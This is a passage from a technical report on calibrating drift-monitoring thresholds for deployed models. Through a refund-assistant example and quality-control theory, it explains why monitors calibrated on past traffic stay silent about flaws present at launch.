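The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the observed one. It is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. The team can run the simulation before any current data arrive. The simulation treats the reference shares as exact, so a team with a small reference sample would need to simulate that sample too. It also assumes that cases are independent. Twenty questions from one frustrated customer are not independent, and they make PSI vary more than it does in the simulation.

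eBay has used thresholds based on sample size to monitor its online experiments. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, describe software that assigns users at random to 100 buckets, which should be equally full. On data from 306 experiments without a fault, PSI raised no false alarms, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised one, and Pearson's chi-square test raised 31. When they added surplus users to some buckets in another set of experiments, PSI caught 32 of 33 faults.

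The comparison makes PSI look better than it is. eBay knows the correct share of every bucket exactly, so the 1/m term in the threshold should be zero. Nie and colleagues instead set m equal to n, which doubles the threshold and would reduce false alarms for any statistic. PSI could still detect the faults because every experiment had at least half a million cases.

eBay's reference also differs from the retailer's in kind. It is the even split that the software is supposed to produce, not a record of past traffic, so the detector can catch an uneven split on the first day.

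### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the large-sample problem

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test is a common alternative for signals with a natural order, such as reply length. For each length, a program computes the share of replies at or below that length in the reference data and in the current data. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any length. The program then computes a p-value from this statistic and raises an alert if the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%.

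With enough data, the test detects changes too small to matter. In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, the share of men rose from 50% to 50.5% among 100,000 customers. The p-value is 0.15% if the test treats the original 50% as exact. If the test allows for the original 100,000 customers also being a sample, the p-value is about 2.5%, still below the usual 5%. With only 1,000 customers at review, the same rise would have a p-value of about 75%.

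PSI has the same problem when a team uses critical values based on sample size. The PSI in this case is only 0.0001, but it exceeds the critical value for two bins and 100,000 cases. A rise in the retailer's refund questions from 10% to 10.3% of 100,000 questions in a day would also be highly significant, though nobody would want an alert about it.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu used a KS test to compare their 10,000 simulated PSI values with the chi-square curve and got a p-value of 3%. They describe this as no significant deviation at conventional levels, but 3% is below 5%, so the test rejected the curve at that level. Their practical conclusion still holds, because the largest gap was about 1.5 percentage points, too small to matter for setting a threshold.

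One remedy is to measure the size of the change without regard to sample size. du Pisanie and colleagues review several such measures:

- The largest relative change divides the change in each bin's share by its reference share and takes the maximum.
- The effect size divides each change by √(q(1 − q)), then averages the results with the reference shares as weights.
- The overlap adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin.

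| Measure | Limit used or suggested | Men, 50% to 50.5% | Wrong replies, 4% to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.029 |
| Largest relative change | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Effect size | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Overlap | None | 0.995 | 0.96 |

All four measures are negligible for the trivial change in the share of men. When errors double, only the relative change and the effect size exceed their limits.

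Both have drawbacks. The relative change is sensitive to noise in small bins. In one simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, it reached 0.24 for income, although income had not changed, because one group happened to grow from about 3% of customers to 3.7%. In the retailer's sample of 500, chance alone would push it past 0.2 on about three days in ten.

The effect size works well here because there are only two bins. If the retailer split the right replies evenly into nine topics, the wrong replies would have a weight of only 4%, and the effect size would fall from 0.20 to 0.02.

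Potgieter and colleagues test whether any bin's share has moved by more than a tolerance that the bank sets in advance, which separates changes that matter from those that are merely detectable. However, the tolerance they recommend is a multiple of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the portfolio grows. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal bins, it is about 15 borrowers per bin of 500. A tolerance based on the losses the bank could bear would not shrink as the portfolio grows.

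### False alarms over 30 days without drift

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested how often drift detectors raise false alarms in daily use. The dataset had about 30,000 records with 14 features, including age. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the reference data, so nothing had changed and every alarm was false. PSI used ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, and the KS test used a significance level of 5%. The table gives averages over five runs.

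| Batch size | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 | Days with a KS alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

PSI alarms fell as batch size grew, as the theory predicts, but not by as much. If the 14 features were independent, each with ten equally full bins, and any one of them could trigger the day's alarm, the chi-square formula would predict alarms on almost all 30 days at a batch size of 50, about 7 days at 100, and less than one day at 150. Thinly filled bins could explain the excess alarms, but Singh does not investigate the cause.

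The KS results are harder to accept. Fourteen independent tests at 5% would raise at least one false alarm on about 15 of 30 days, but the preprint reports 0.4 or fewer. Related features or tied values would lower the count, though probably not by that much.

The preprint also evaluates the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests to limit false alarms when a team runs many at once. According to the abstract, the correction reduces false alarms but often makes the tests miss real changes. In the detailed results, however, the corrected and uncorrected rows are identical at every batch size for the KS test and for two other tests that compare all features together. This could have happened if the software applied a correction in both runs. The table of detection rates has no corrected rows, so it does not support the claim about missed changes. The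 preprint also wrongly gives the corrected level as 0.007, when 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036.

These errors undermine Singh's recommendation of the KS test as a reliable default, because the test's low false-alarm count may come from a setting that the preprint does not report. They don't affect the PSI results, which involve no significance level.

The safe batch size depends on the bins, the features and the threshold, so 200 is not always enough. Chance values of PSI are roughly inversely proportional to batch size, so a team that used a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.2 would need batches about twice as large for the same false-alarm rate.

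## Setting alert thresholds from past traffic

The PSI cut-off of 0.10 is the same for every system, and a chi-square critical value accounts only for random sampling variation. Signals also vary for ordinary reasons, such as weekends or promotions. Many monitoring tools therefore set the alert threshold from the system's past data.

### The mean plus or minus three standard deviations

NannyML's *Thresholds* describes the library's usual method. The software divides the reference period into chunks, such as days, and computes a metric for each one, which can be an error rate or a drift statistic. It then sets thresholds three standard deviations above and below the mean of these values. Any later chunk whose value falls outside that range triggers an alert. Such thresholds are control limits, because they come from the system's own past variation.

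Suppose the refund assistant's daily error rate varies only because graders see a random 500 replies. The limits then follow from a formula that quality engineers use for proportions, which University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives as

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the average proportion and n is the sample size. With p = 0.04 and n = 500, the standard deviation is 0.88 percentage points, so the control limits are about 1.4% and 6.6%. The monitor raises an alert if graders find 34 or more wrong replies in a day, or 6 or fewer. The usual 20 is in the middle of the permitted range.

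eCampusOntario bases such charts on the rule that about 99.7% of sample proportions fall within three standard deviations of the mean. The more precise figure for a normal distribution is 99.73%, so false alarms occur 0.27% of the time, or about one day a year. An exact calculation for 500 replies gives a false-alarm rate of 0.24%.

NannyML estimates the standard deviation from the chunks themselves, and with 28 daily values the estimate is typically off by about 14%. Limits set at three estimated standard deviations could therefore be at 2.6 or 3.4 true ones, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9% or 0.07%. If the assistant really does worse at weekends, that difference increases the estimate and widens the limits.

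A team can disable either limit or set it to a constant that doesn't depend on the reference data. The Minnesota guide similarly lets users calculate limits from the data or set them around a standard they specify, which could be the owner's 0.5%.

WhyLabs, another monitoring vendor, also documents a default threshold set in standard deviations from a past mean, with a rolling reference window of 7 to 28 days. For metrics with a weekly or monthly pattern, it offers a forecasting model, fitted by default to the previous 30 days, that raises an alert when a value falls outside its 95% interval. Even if the forecasts are accurate, about one check in 20 will give a false alarm, far more than with a three-standard-deviation rule.

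### A percentile of past scores

An anomaly score is a number that a model gives to an item, with higher values for more unusual items. These scores are often skewed, which makes standard deviations a poor basis for a threshold. A team can instead set the threshold at a high percentile of past scores.

Seldon's *Isolation Forest* documents a detector that sets its alert threshold from past data. The user supplies a batch of this data and estimates what percentage of it is normal, for example 95%. Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.od.isolationforest* shows that the software sets the threshold at that percentile of the batch's scores. With an estimate of 95%, the detector flags the highest-scoring 5% of the batch, whatever the batch contains.

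The conformal p-value gives this idea an exact guarantee. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, define it as

p = (1 + number of reference items that score at least as high as the new item) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of reference items. The monitor raises an alert if p is at or below a chosen level α. Suppose the retailer has 999 reference replies and seven of them score at least as high as a new one. Then p is 8/1,000, or 0.8%, which triggers an alert at α = 1%.

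The guarantee comes from ranking. If the new reply comes from the same distribution as the 999 reference replies, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all of them are sorted by score. It has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten, so the false-alarm rate is 1%. Ties can only lower that rate. This holds for any scoring model, good or bad, that the team didn't train on the reference replies, and it holds whether or not those replies were right.

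At a false-alarm rate of 1% per reply, the detector would still flag 1,000 of the retailer's 100,000 daily replies when nothing had changed. To get one false flag a day, the retailer would need α = 0.001%. With n reference replies, p can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so the retailer would need at least 99,999 of them.

The guarantee is also an average over all the reference sets a team might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that a team with an unlucky set can get systematically invalid results. With 999 reference replies and α = 1%, the actual false-alarm rate would be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of teams. Each team's rate stays the same until it changes its reference set. The paper constructs stricter p-values that are valid with high probability for the particular set in use.

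When a drift score describes a whole batch, past and current batches must be the same size. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a proposed monitor for AI agents that measures how far the average embedding of an agent's recent reasoning has moved from a reference average. Each current window held 100 items, but the threshold came from comparing halves of a 500-item reference sample. Averages of 100 items vary more than averages of 250, so an unchanged agent exceeded the threshold about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Resampling the reference data in windows of 100 items restored the intended rate.

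### Rules inferred from a baseline file

Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor, a cloud service from AWS, can generate a list of rules from a file of past data. According to AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)*, the list records each column's data type, the share of entries that are filled in (completeness), and whether the numbers are all non-negative. For text columns with few distinct values, it also includes the values observed. The monitor then checks later files against these rules.

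AWS's *Schema for Violations (constraint_violations.json file)* explains that the baseline step "suggests" a completeness value for each column. Suppose the retailer logs whether each item was on sale, but a faulty link to the order system left that column blank for 30% of questions in the baseline file. The suggested completeness would be 70%, so later files with 30% of the column blank would pass, even though those blanks might be why the assistant promises refunds on sale goods. Similarly, a wrong value in the baseline file goes on the list of known values.

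These are suggestions, so an engineer who knows the column should always be full can set completeness to 100%. The software can't infer this from the file because it has no information about what the column is for.

SageMaker also compares the distributions of the baseline and current data. By default, it reports a violation when the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic between them exceeds 0.1. This threshold is a constant, but the baseline still comes from past data. If the retailer supplied the graders' verdicts as a column, the bad edit that raised errors from 4% to 9% would produce a statistic of only 0.05, and SageMaker would not report a violation unless errors exceeded 14%.

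### Why calibration controls false alarms

Calibrating a threshold means choosing it so that the monitor behaves as desired on some set of data. A team can use past traffic to count how often a proposed threshold would have raised an alert. If the team assumes that nothing was wrong during that period, it must treat all of those alerts as false. It can't count missed faults the same way, because the logs rarely record which faults went unnoticed.

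The standard mathematical formulation also sets the threshold from reference behaviour. In *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, a monitor raises an alert the first time a statistic exceeds a bound b, which is "chosen to control false alarms under a reference regime". How quickly the monitor detects a fault depends on the fault.

The refund example shows the trade-off. The retailer can calculate the false alarms below from its 4% reference rate alone, but to calculate the chance of detection, it has to assume how large the fault will be.

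| Width of limits | Wrong replies that trigger an alert | False alarms | Chance of an alert on a day with 6% errors | Chance on a day with 9% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 29 or more, 11 or fewer | 19 a year | 60% | Over 99% |
| 3 standard deviations | 34 or more, 6 or fewer | About 1 a year | 25% | 97% |
| 4 standard deviations | 38 or more, 2 or fewer | 1 in 17 years | 8% | 88% |

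With limits at three standard deviations, the monitor would probably catch the bad edit on the first day. A lasting rise from 4% to 6% would take four days on average to trigger an alert, during which the assistant would give about 8,000 extra wrong replies.

Two detectors with the same false-alarm rate can differ greatly in what they catch. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) set thresholds on normal data for a target false-alarm rate of 1%, then measured the results on new data.

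| Dataset | False-alarm rate achieved | Anomalies detected |
|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 0.96% | 100% |
| KDD-smtp | 1.06% | 68% |
| Mammography | 1.08% | 34% |
| Shuttle | 1.14% | 99% |

The calibration worked almost equally well on all four datasets, but the detector missed two-thirds of the anomalies in the mammography data. Lowering the target false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduced detection there from 34% to 20%. On two datasets with more variables, the false-alarm rate rose above the target because the underlying model described normal data less well.

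Singh gives a more extreme example, a test called maximum mean discrepancy that compares all features together. In daily batches of 200 records, it raised no more than 0.4 false alarms in 30 days, which would make it one of the best detectors in the study if they were judged on false alarms alone. But it detected none of the shifts that Singh introduced, not even a 20-year shift in the age column.

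A team needs real or simulated faults to choose a threshold based on what it catches. The retailer could insert replies it knows are wrong into old traffic and count how many it takes to trigger an alert.

### Fifty signals checked every hour

A false-alarm rate of 0.27% per check can still produce many false alerts. If the retailer checks 50 signals every hour, it makes 1,200 checks a day and gets an average of about 3.2 false alerts a day, or nearly 1,200 a year. When signals are correlated, the false alerts tend to come in bursts, but the average stays the same. Singh warns of alarm fatigue, in which engineers begin to ignore alerts or switch them off.

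If the retailer accepts a 5% chance of at least one false alert in a day, the Bonferroni correction limits each of the 1,200 checks to a false-alarm rate of 0.05/1,200, or about 0.004%. The correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. This holds for correlated signals too, although the correction is then stricter than necessary.

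Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.004% makes the monitor less sensitive, because it moves the limits from three standard deviations to 4.1. For the graded sample, an alert then takes 38 wrong replies, as in the last row of the refund table. The chance of catching a rise in the error rate to 6% on a given day falls from 25% to 8%.

The shares don't have to be equal. The retailer could leave the graded sample, which it checks once a day, at 0.27% and divide the remaining 4.73% among the hourly signals. The graded sample, which is the most informative signal, would then lose no sensitivity, and almost all of the loss would fall on the hourly signals.

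Merging signals also reduces the number of checks, but it can hide a fault. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a drop in quality in only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop, even when an expensive grader checked 30% of the items. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same amount of grading, even with a Bonferroni correction for the extra checks.

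### Methods for continuous checking

Checking a single signal many times causes the same problem, because each check is another opportunity for random variation to cross the threshold. Li tested this on a monitor for automatic graders, which can change when their provider updates the model. The monitor kept a fixed set of 200 items that people had already rated, and had the grader score one of them after every five items of a 1,200-item stream. A common method applies a statistical test at the 5% level after every new score. When the grader had not changed, this test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on assistant replies and 67% of runs on summaries.

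Sequential methods are designed for repeated checking. One such method, the e-process, is like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each new observation that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler doesn't expect to gain money and has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. A monitor that raises an alert at 100 dollars therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often anyone checks it. Li ran ten of these monitors on the assistant replies, one for increases and one for decreases in each of five quality ratings, so the total risk of a false alarm was at most 10%.

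The e-process raised false alarms in 3% of runs on both datasets. It detected a real change of grader version in 97% of runs on assistant replies and 83% on summaries. Li also calibrated Page-Hinkley, an older method that adds up deviations from an average, on 60 streams without a change. Its false alarms stayed within the 10% limit, but it detected the version change in only 8% and 40% of runs. Li designed the monitor that uses the e-process, so an independent comparison would be useful.

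*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reports that a similar guarantee held in practice. In a question-answering task, false alarms stayed below the 15% target at every time step. Both methods still need a reference. Li's monitor for the system itself raises an alert when quality, scored from 0 to 1, falls more than 0.05 below its average in earlier data that Li treats as sound.

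### Calibrated thresholds on new traffic

A threshold that works well on the reference period can fail if live traffic differs even slightly. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) compared monitors for a safety classifier, a model that decides whether an exchange with a chatbot is safe. They adapted an existing method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), to count the items on which the classifier had low confidence and accumulate evidence that their share had risen.

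Each monitor's alert threshold was set by replaying past traffic. The first 2,000 items of a drift-free stream were used to generate 4,000 artificial streams of 19,000 items each, and the threshold was chosen to keep the risk of a false alarm over a whole stream at or below 30%. Low-confidence items made up 6.1% of the ATC monitor's calibration data but 7.3% of the live traffic, and ATC raised an alarm on all 90 drift-free runs.

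A monitor that accumulates evidence for long enough will report even an error this small in its reference rate as drift. In 2,000 items, the gap is the difference between 122 low-confidence items and 146, about two standard deviations, which can happen by chance. In 19,000 items, the difference is between about 1,160 and 1,390, or seven standard deviations.

The 90 runs were random draws from one composed stream, so this is closer to one failed calibration observed 90 times than to 90 separate failures. On the same data, Sandoval and Topcu's own monitor raised only 14 false alarms in 90 runs, and a windowed Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the classifier's scores raised none. Both detected all 100 simulated attack campaigns.

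ATC did much better when its threshold allowed for uncertainty in the measured rate. At an allowance of 5% per stream, that threshold raised an alarm on 8 of the 90 runs, compared with 87 for a threshold that treated the rate as exact. The retailer can likewise allow for uncertainty by treating its 4% as an estimate. The margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points either way with 14,000 graded replies, but would be 1.7 points with a single day's 500.

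In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) examined the opposite failure, in which a threshold strict enough to prevent false alarms also hides real faults. Oda tested detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 items, and some of the streams changed halfway through. Four of the detectors tracked a model's errors. Oda ran them first at their default settings and then, where possible, at settings that produced no false alarms on streams that did not change.

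| Detector | False-alarm rate at default settings | Result when calibrated to no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.18 | Missed 60% of the changes in SEA streams |
| DDM | 0.65 | No such setting found |
| EDDM | 1.00 | No such setting found |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.13 | Missed all the changes in SEA streams |

In the SEA streams, the rule that determines the right answer shifts moderately. Retraining the model after the change raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.7%, so the fault that Page-Hinkley missed lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, as much as the bad edit does for the retailer. At default settings, Page-Hinkley had missed only 5% of changes across the benchmark.

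Oda's own detector had no false alarms and no misses, but it needs the right answers to arrive soon after the predictions. The benchmark is also small, with ten runs for each kind of stream. Oda calculates that no errors in 40 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

Oda also re-implemented WATCH, a 2025 monitor designed for continuous checking. On two of five new streams without drift, its main test raised an alarm at every threshold Oda tried, including thresholds that had produced no false alarms on the calibration streams. Before relying on a threshold, a team can check for this problem by setting it on one part of the reference period and counting alerts on another part.

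## Why a flaw present at launch raises no alert

Teams calibrate alert thresholds on past traffic so that a monitor stays quiet while nothing changes. A steady launch flaw doesn't change, so a monitor that works exactly as designed will stay quiet about it. The argument has three premises:

1. Whether the monitor raises an alert depends only on how far the current window differs from the reference period.
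2. The team has set the threshold so that alerts are rare when both batches come from the same distribution. The false-alarm rate is α.
3. A steady launch flaw is present in both batches to the same degree, so they do come from the same distribution.

The chance of an alert on any check is therefore α, regardless of how much harm the flaw does. A monitor with an α of 1% has a 1% chance of raising an alert whether the flaw is a spelling mistake or a promise of money that the retailer doesn't owe.

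The chi-square formula for the Population Stability Index (PSI) values expected by chance illustrates why a flaw present at launch raises no alert. The formula uses the two sample sizes and the number of bins, but no error rate.

### The refund assistant at different launch rates

With three-standard-deviation limits and a 4% error rate at launch, the retailer's monitor raises an alert about once a year, by chance.

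If the assistant had launched with a different error rate, the limits would have moved with it. The table applies the same rule to four launch rates, each staying constant afterwards.

| Error rate since launch | Wrong replies a day | Wrong replies in the sample that trigger an alert | Chance of an alert per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 8 or more | 0.41% |
| 4% | 4,000 | 34 or more, 6 or fewer | 0.24% |
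| 20% | 20,000 | 127 or more, 73 or fewer | 0.30% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 284 or more, 216 or fewer | 0.27% |

An assistant that gets half its replies wrong is slightly less likely to trigger an alert than one that meets the owner's limit of 0.5%. This is because counts of rare events are skewed. In an example from NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, where the count averages 0.8, skew raises the risk of exceeding the upper limit by chance from 0.1% to 0.9%.

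Going 365 days without an alert is therefore no evidence that the assistant is sound. The chance of this is about 42% if the assistant launched at 4%, and about 22% if it launched at 0.5%.

Growth in traffic doesn't trigger an alert either. If traffic rises tenfold, the assistant gives 40,000 wrong replies a day, but a random sample of 500 still contains about 20 of them. If the retailer also grades ten times as many replies, the alert limits tighten to between 3.2% and 4.8%, and the error rate of 4% is still in the middle. The larger sample lets the monitor detect smaller changes in the error rate, but the rate hasn't changed.

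The yearly chance alert might expose the flaw. NIST advises looking for an assignable cause, meaning something specific that disturbed the process, whenever a point falls outside the limits. An engineer who follows that advice will find nothing that began that day. But if the engineer reads the 34 wrong replies and knows the refund policy, the flaw will be obvious.

### The alert that follows a repair

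Suppose someone at the retailer notices the fault and corrects the assistant's instructions, and the error rate falls to the tolerated 0.5%. The daily sample now contains two or three wrong replies on average. On about 98.6% of days it contains six or fewer, which is below the lower control limit. The monitor therefore raises an alert almost every day, although it raised almost none when the assistant was giving eight times as many wrong replies.

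If the fault comes back, the daily count returns to about 20 and the alerts stop. An engineer watching only the dashboard would think the system had recovered. If the retailer also had software that automatically reversed the latest change after an alert, that software would restore the faulty instructions.

Whether PSI raises an alert depends on the threshold. The drop from 4% to 0.5% gives a PSI of 0.074, the same as a rise from 0.5% to 4%. That value is above the critical value for the retailer's sample sizes but below the usual cut-off of 0.10, so a team that uses the cut-off would get no alert for either the flaw or its repair.

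An alert about an improvement can still be useful. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) describes a freight company where 102 of 150 drivers had made no more than four mistakes in a year, far more than expected by chance. Deming recommended studying how they did it. The retailer might likewise want to know why its error rate had fallen.

Switching off the lower limit would end the alerts after the repair, but the upper limit would stay at 34 wrong replies. The error rate could then climb from 0.5% back to 4% with almost no chance of an alert.

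### Monitors that look only for harmful changes

Some monitors are designed to ignore improvements and harmless changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a sensible warning method should detect harmful shifts, ignore benign ones, and allow continuous monitoring without more false alarms. Its method tests whether a risk, such as the error rate, has increased significantly from its level on the training distribution.

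*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* writes the condition for an alarm as

R̄ₜ > R₀ + ε

where R̄ₜ is the running risk at time t, R₀ is the source risk, and ε is a tolerance that the team chooses. If the retailer used the launch period as its source and set ε at half a percentage point, the monitor would look for an error rate above 4.5%. A repair would no longer trigger an alert.

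The launch flaw wouldn't trigger an alarm here either. The method limits the chance of an alarm while the running risk stays at or below R₀ + ε, and a constant 4% meets that condition, so the guarantee against false alarms also covers the launch flaw. These methods do have one advantage over monitors that track only inputs. The team has to estimate R₀ before monitoring starts, so the retailer would have the 4% figure on file and could compare it with the owner's 0.5%.

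### SageMaker's rule for bias

Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor applies a one-sided rule of this kind to fairness. One of its bias metrics is the difference in positive proportions in predicted labels (DPPL). If a lending model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in another, the DPPL is 0.2. A DPPL of zero means both groups have the same approval rate.

According to AWS's *Bias Drift Violations*, the monitor logs a violation if the current value is further from zero than the value in the baseline file. In AWS's example, the baseline is 0.2, so a later value of 0.1 is not a violation but −0.3 is. By the same rule, a model that stays at 0.2 for years never causes a violation. Neither does one that moves to −0.19, although it now favours the other group by almost as much.

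AWS also publishes a sample report in which a DPPL of −0.079 counts as a violation. Under the rule, the baseline for that model must have been closer to zero. So a model with a disparity of about 8 percentage points can fail the check while a model whose disparity stays at 20 points passes.

The baseline value comes from the model itself. AWS describes a baselining job that runs the model on a dataset and measures its predictions. The scheduled monitor detects this job automatically and starts once the job has finished. Unless someone reads the result before the monitor starts, nobody has decided whether a disparity of 0.2 is acceptable.

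Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022) explain the purpose of the bias monitor in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* by saying that the initial data or model "may not have been biased", but drift can make the model's outcomes biased over time. The wording allows for a biased model at launch, but they set out to detect bias that appears later.

Their test shows how much depends on the range the monitor treats as acceptable. They used the Adult dataset, a set of public census records in which the share of positive outcomes differed between two groups by 0.199. They changed only the acceptable range and ran the alarm procedure 100 times for each setting.

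| Label in the test | Acceptable range | Alarms in 100 runs, with about 2,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | −0.219 to 0.219 | Almost always 0 |
| Medium bias | −0.109 to 0.109 | Almost always 100 |
| High bias | Exactly 0 | Almost always 100 |

They built the "no bias" range by adding 10% to the measured disparity. This is a reasonable way to test whether an alarm procedure works, and they disclose that they simulated the three cases by changing the range. But a team that builds its range this way in live use will get the result in the first row for any disparity its model had at launch.

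SageMaker also lets users set an allowed range that doesn't depend on the baseline. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* gives the example of −0.1 to 0.1. Every two days, say, the software computes the DPPL on recent data with a confidence interval (a range likely to contain the true value), and raises an alert if that interval lies entirely outside the allowed range. A disparity of 0.2 at launch would therefore trigger an alert once enough data had narrowed the interval.

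Amazon closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*, though existing customers can still use it. The suggested replacement, described in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, still compares each group's results with the training baseline, but AWS tells users to define their own fairness thresholds, such as the largest acceptable gap between groups. The replacement also has fixed default minimums for model quality, including 80% accuracy. A fixed minimum can catch a flaw present at launch if it reflects what the owner needs. The refund assistant, with 96% accuracy, would easily pass the 80% minimum.

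### In control but not capable

Quality engineers have long distinguished control from capability. A process is in control when its results vary only by chance around a stable average, and capable when almost all of its output meets the specification. NIST's *What is Process Capability?* defines capability as a comparison between the output of an in-control process and its specification limits, which this report calls acceptance limits.

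"Control limits are not specification limits," Deming wrote. A worker uses control limits to decide whether to adjust a machine or leave it alone. Specification limits come from what the product has to do.

In *Process Capability Analysis*, Leavengood and Reeb (2015) call stability the "voice of the process" and capability the "voice of the customer". Their example is a fictional maker of wooden handles, which should have a moisture content between 4% and 8%. The process is stable, with an average of 6.5% and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. If moisture follows a normal distribution, about 9% of the handles are too moist and 1.3% too dry. The company makes 5,000 handles a day and loses $12 on each faulty one, so the stable process costs it just over $130,000 a month.

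Engineers often summarise capability with the index

Cpk = min[(USL − μ) / 3σ, (μ − LSL) / 3σ]

where USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. It measures the distance from the average to the nearer limit, in units of three standard deviations. NIST looks for at least 1.0, and the handle process has 0.45. If the company brought the average to 6% and the standard deviation down to 0.86, the index would rise to 0.77 and the share of faulty handles would fall to about 2%.

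For work that is either right or wrong, the average share of defects can serve as the measure of capability. Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, shows a chart of the defects made by 20 production workers. All the points are within the control limits, and Deming gives their average, 2%, as the capability of the process. The refund assistant is also in control, but its capability by the same measure is 4%, so it is not capable of meeting the 0.5% the owner needs.

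Conversely, if an assistant's error rate rose from 0.1% at launch to 0.4%, the assistant would be out of control and its monitor would soon raise an alert, even though the owner could tolerate the new rate.

Deming attributes the two kinds of trouble to special causes and common causes. Special causes affect a particular worker or machine, and a control chart can detect them. Common causes are faults of the whole system and affect everyone's work alike. At a small shoe factory, operators lost a lot of time rethreading their sewing machines because the owner had bought cheap thread. The owner blamed the operators' inexperience and carelessness, but the trouble was the same on every machine. Comparing the machines could not have revealed the problem, just as comparing the refund assistant's weeks can't reveal a flaw present in all of them.

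In his experience, about 85% of trouble came from the system and 15% from special causes. He offered these figures only as a rough indication, and they concern factories and freight companies, so they don't show what share of faults in AI systems were present at launch. His more general point, that statistical control can exist in a climate of "mild but uniform carelessness", applies better to AI.

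Control limits and acceptance limits also call for different responses. If the retailer set an alert at 8 or more wrong replies, a threshold suited to an assistant that meets the 0.5% limit, the flawed assistant would trigger it practically every day. An on-call engineer who checked each morning for what had gone wrong overnight would find nothing, because every day's errors have the same cause. Deming warned that repeatedly adjusting a stable process makes it worse. The retailer needs someone with the authority to change the assistant's instructions or the documents it works from.

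### Testing before launch

The blind spot would matter little if testing before launch caught every serious flaw, and monitoring is meant to supplement that testing. Nigenda and colleagues call measuring a model's initial bias "just a first step". AWS recommends monitoring because checking only during training and deployment might not be enough.

Testing the assistant on 200 questions drawn at random from real customer traffic would almost certainly have caught the refund error. The retailer would have found about eight wrong replies on average, and the chance of finding none would have been about 0.03%. But a test written by staff would have missed the error, even with 2,000 questions, if none of them asked about sale goods.

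Testing can also fail for reasons that have little to do with statistics. Deming lists inadequate prototype testing among the usual faults of a system. He describes manufacturers that did not test products under the conditions in which they would be used, or that ignored the results. Some went ahead anyway to beat a competitor to market.

Better testing makes an assistant less likely to launch with a serious flaw, but it doesn't make a drift detector any more likely to raise an alert about a flaw the tests missed. The detector therefore can't serve as a second check on the tests.

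### Flaws that the owner has accepted

Sometimes an owner knows about a flaw and decides to accept it. The owner then doesn't want an alert, since a daily alert about a known problem would distract people from new ones. Control limits suit this case well because they still detect a further decline.

Deming agrees that the best course is sometimes to accept a process as it is. In one factory, a single skilled worker printed the figures on the dials of instruments made by 100 others. Each faulty imprint was expensive because the instruments had already been calibrated. Her weekly defects were in statistical control, which meant that trying harder would not reduce them. The manager wouldn't consider replacing her, so he could only accept her rate of defects, though Deming added that he could start developing another way to do the job.

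A drift detector behaves the same way whether an owner has accepted a flaw or has never heard of it, so the absence of an alert doesn't show that anyone decided to accept it. Acceptance can also depend on scale. An owner who tolerates 4,000 wrong replies a day may not tolerate 40,000, but the detector will not raise an alert if traffic grows tenfold and the error rate stays the same.

### When more customers ask the affected questions

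The third premise holds only while the mix of traffic stays the same. A constant flaw can surface if more customers start asking questions the assistant gets wrong.

In the refund example, questions about refunds made up 10% of traffic at launch. If all the errors were in replies to those questions, the assistant answered 40% of refund questions wrongly, which gives an overall error rate of 4%. Suppose the share of refund questions then rises to 18% and the assistant doesn't change. The overall error rate becomes 7.2%, and the daily sample contains 36 wrong replies on average. The monitor has about a two-in-three chance of raising an alert each day, so it will probably raise one within a day or two.

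The chance of an alert depends on how far the mix of questions shifts, and in which direction. If refund questions rose from 10% to 12% of the total, the chance of an alert would be only about 3% each day. If they fell to 5%, the chance of an alert for too few wrong replies would be about 13%, even though the assistant would be no better at answering refund questions.

An engineer who investigates the first alert may also stop too early, after finding the obvious and correct explanation that more customers are asking about refunds. To find the flaw, the engineer has to check how well the assistant answers those questions.

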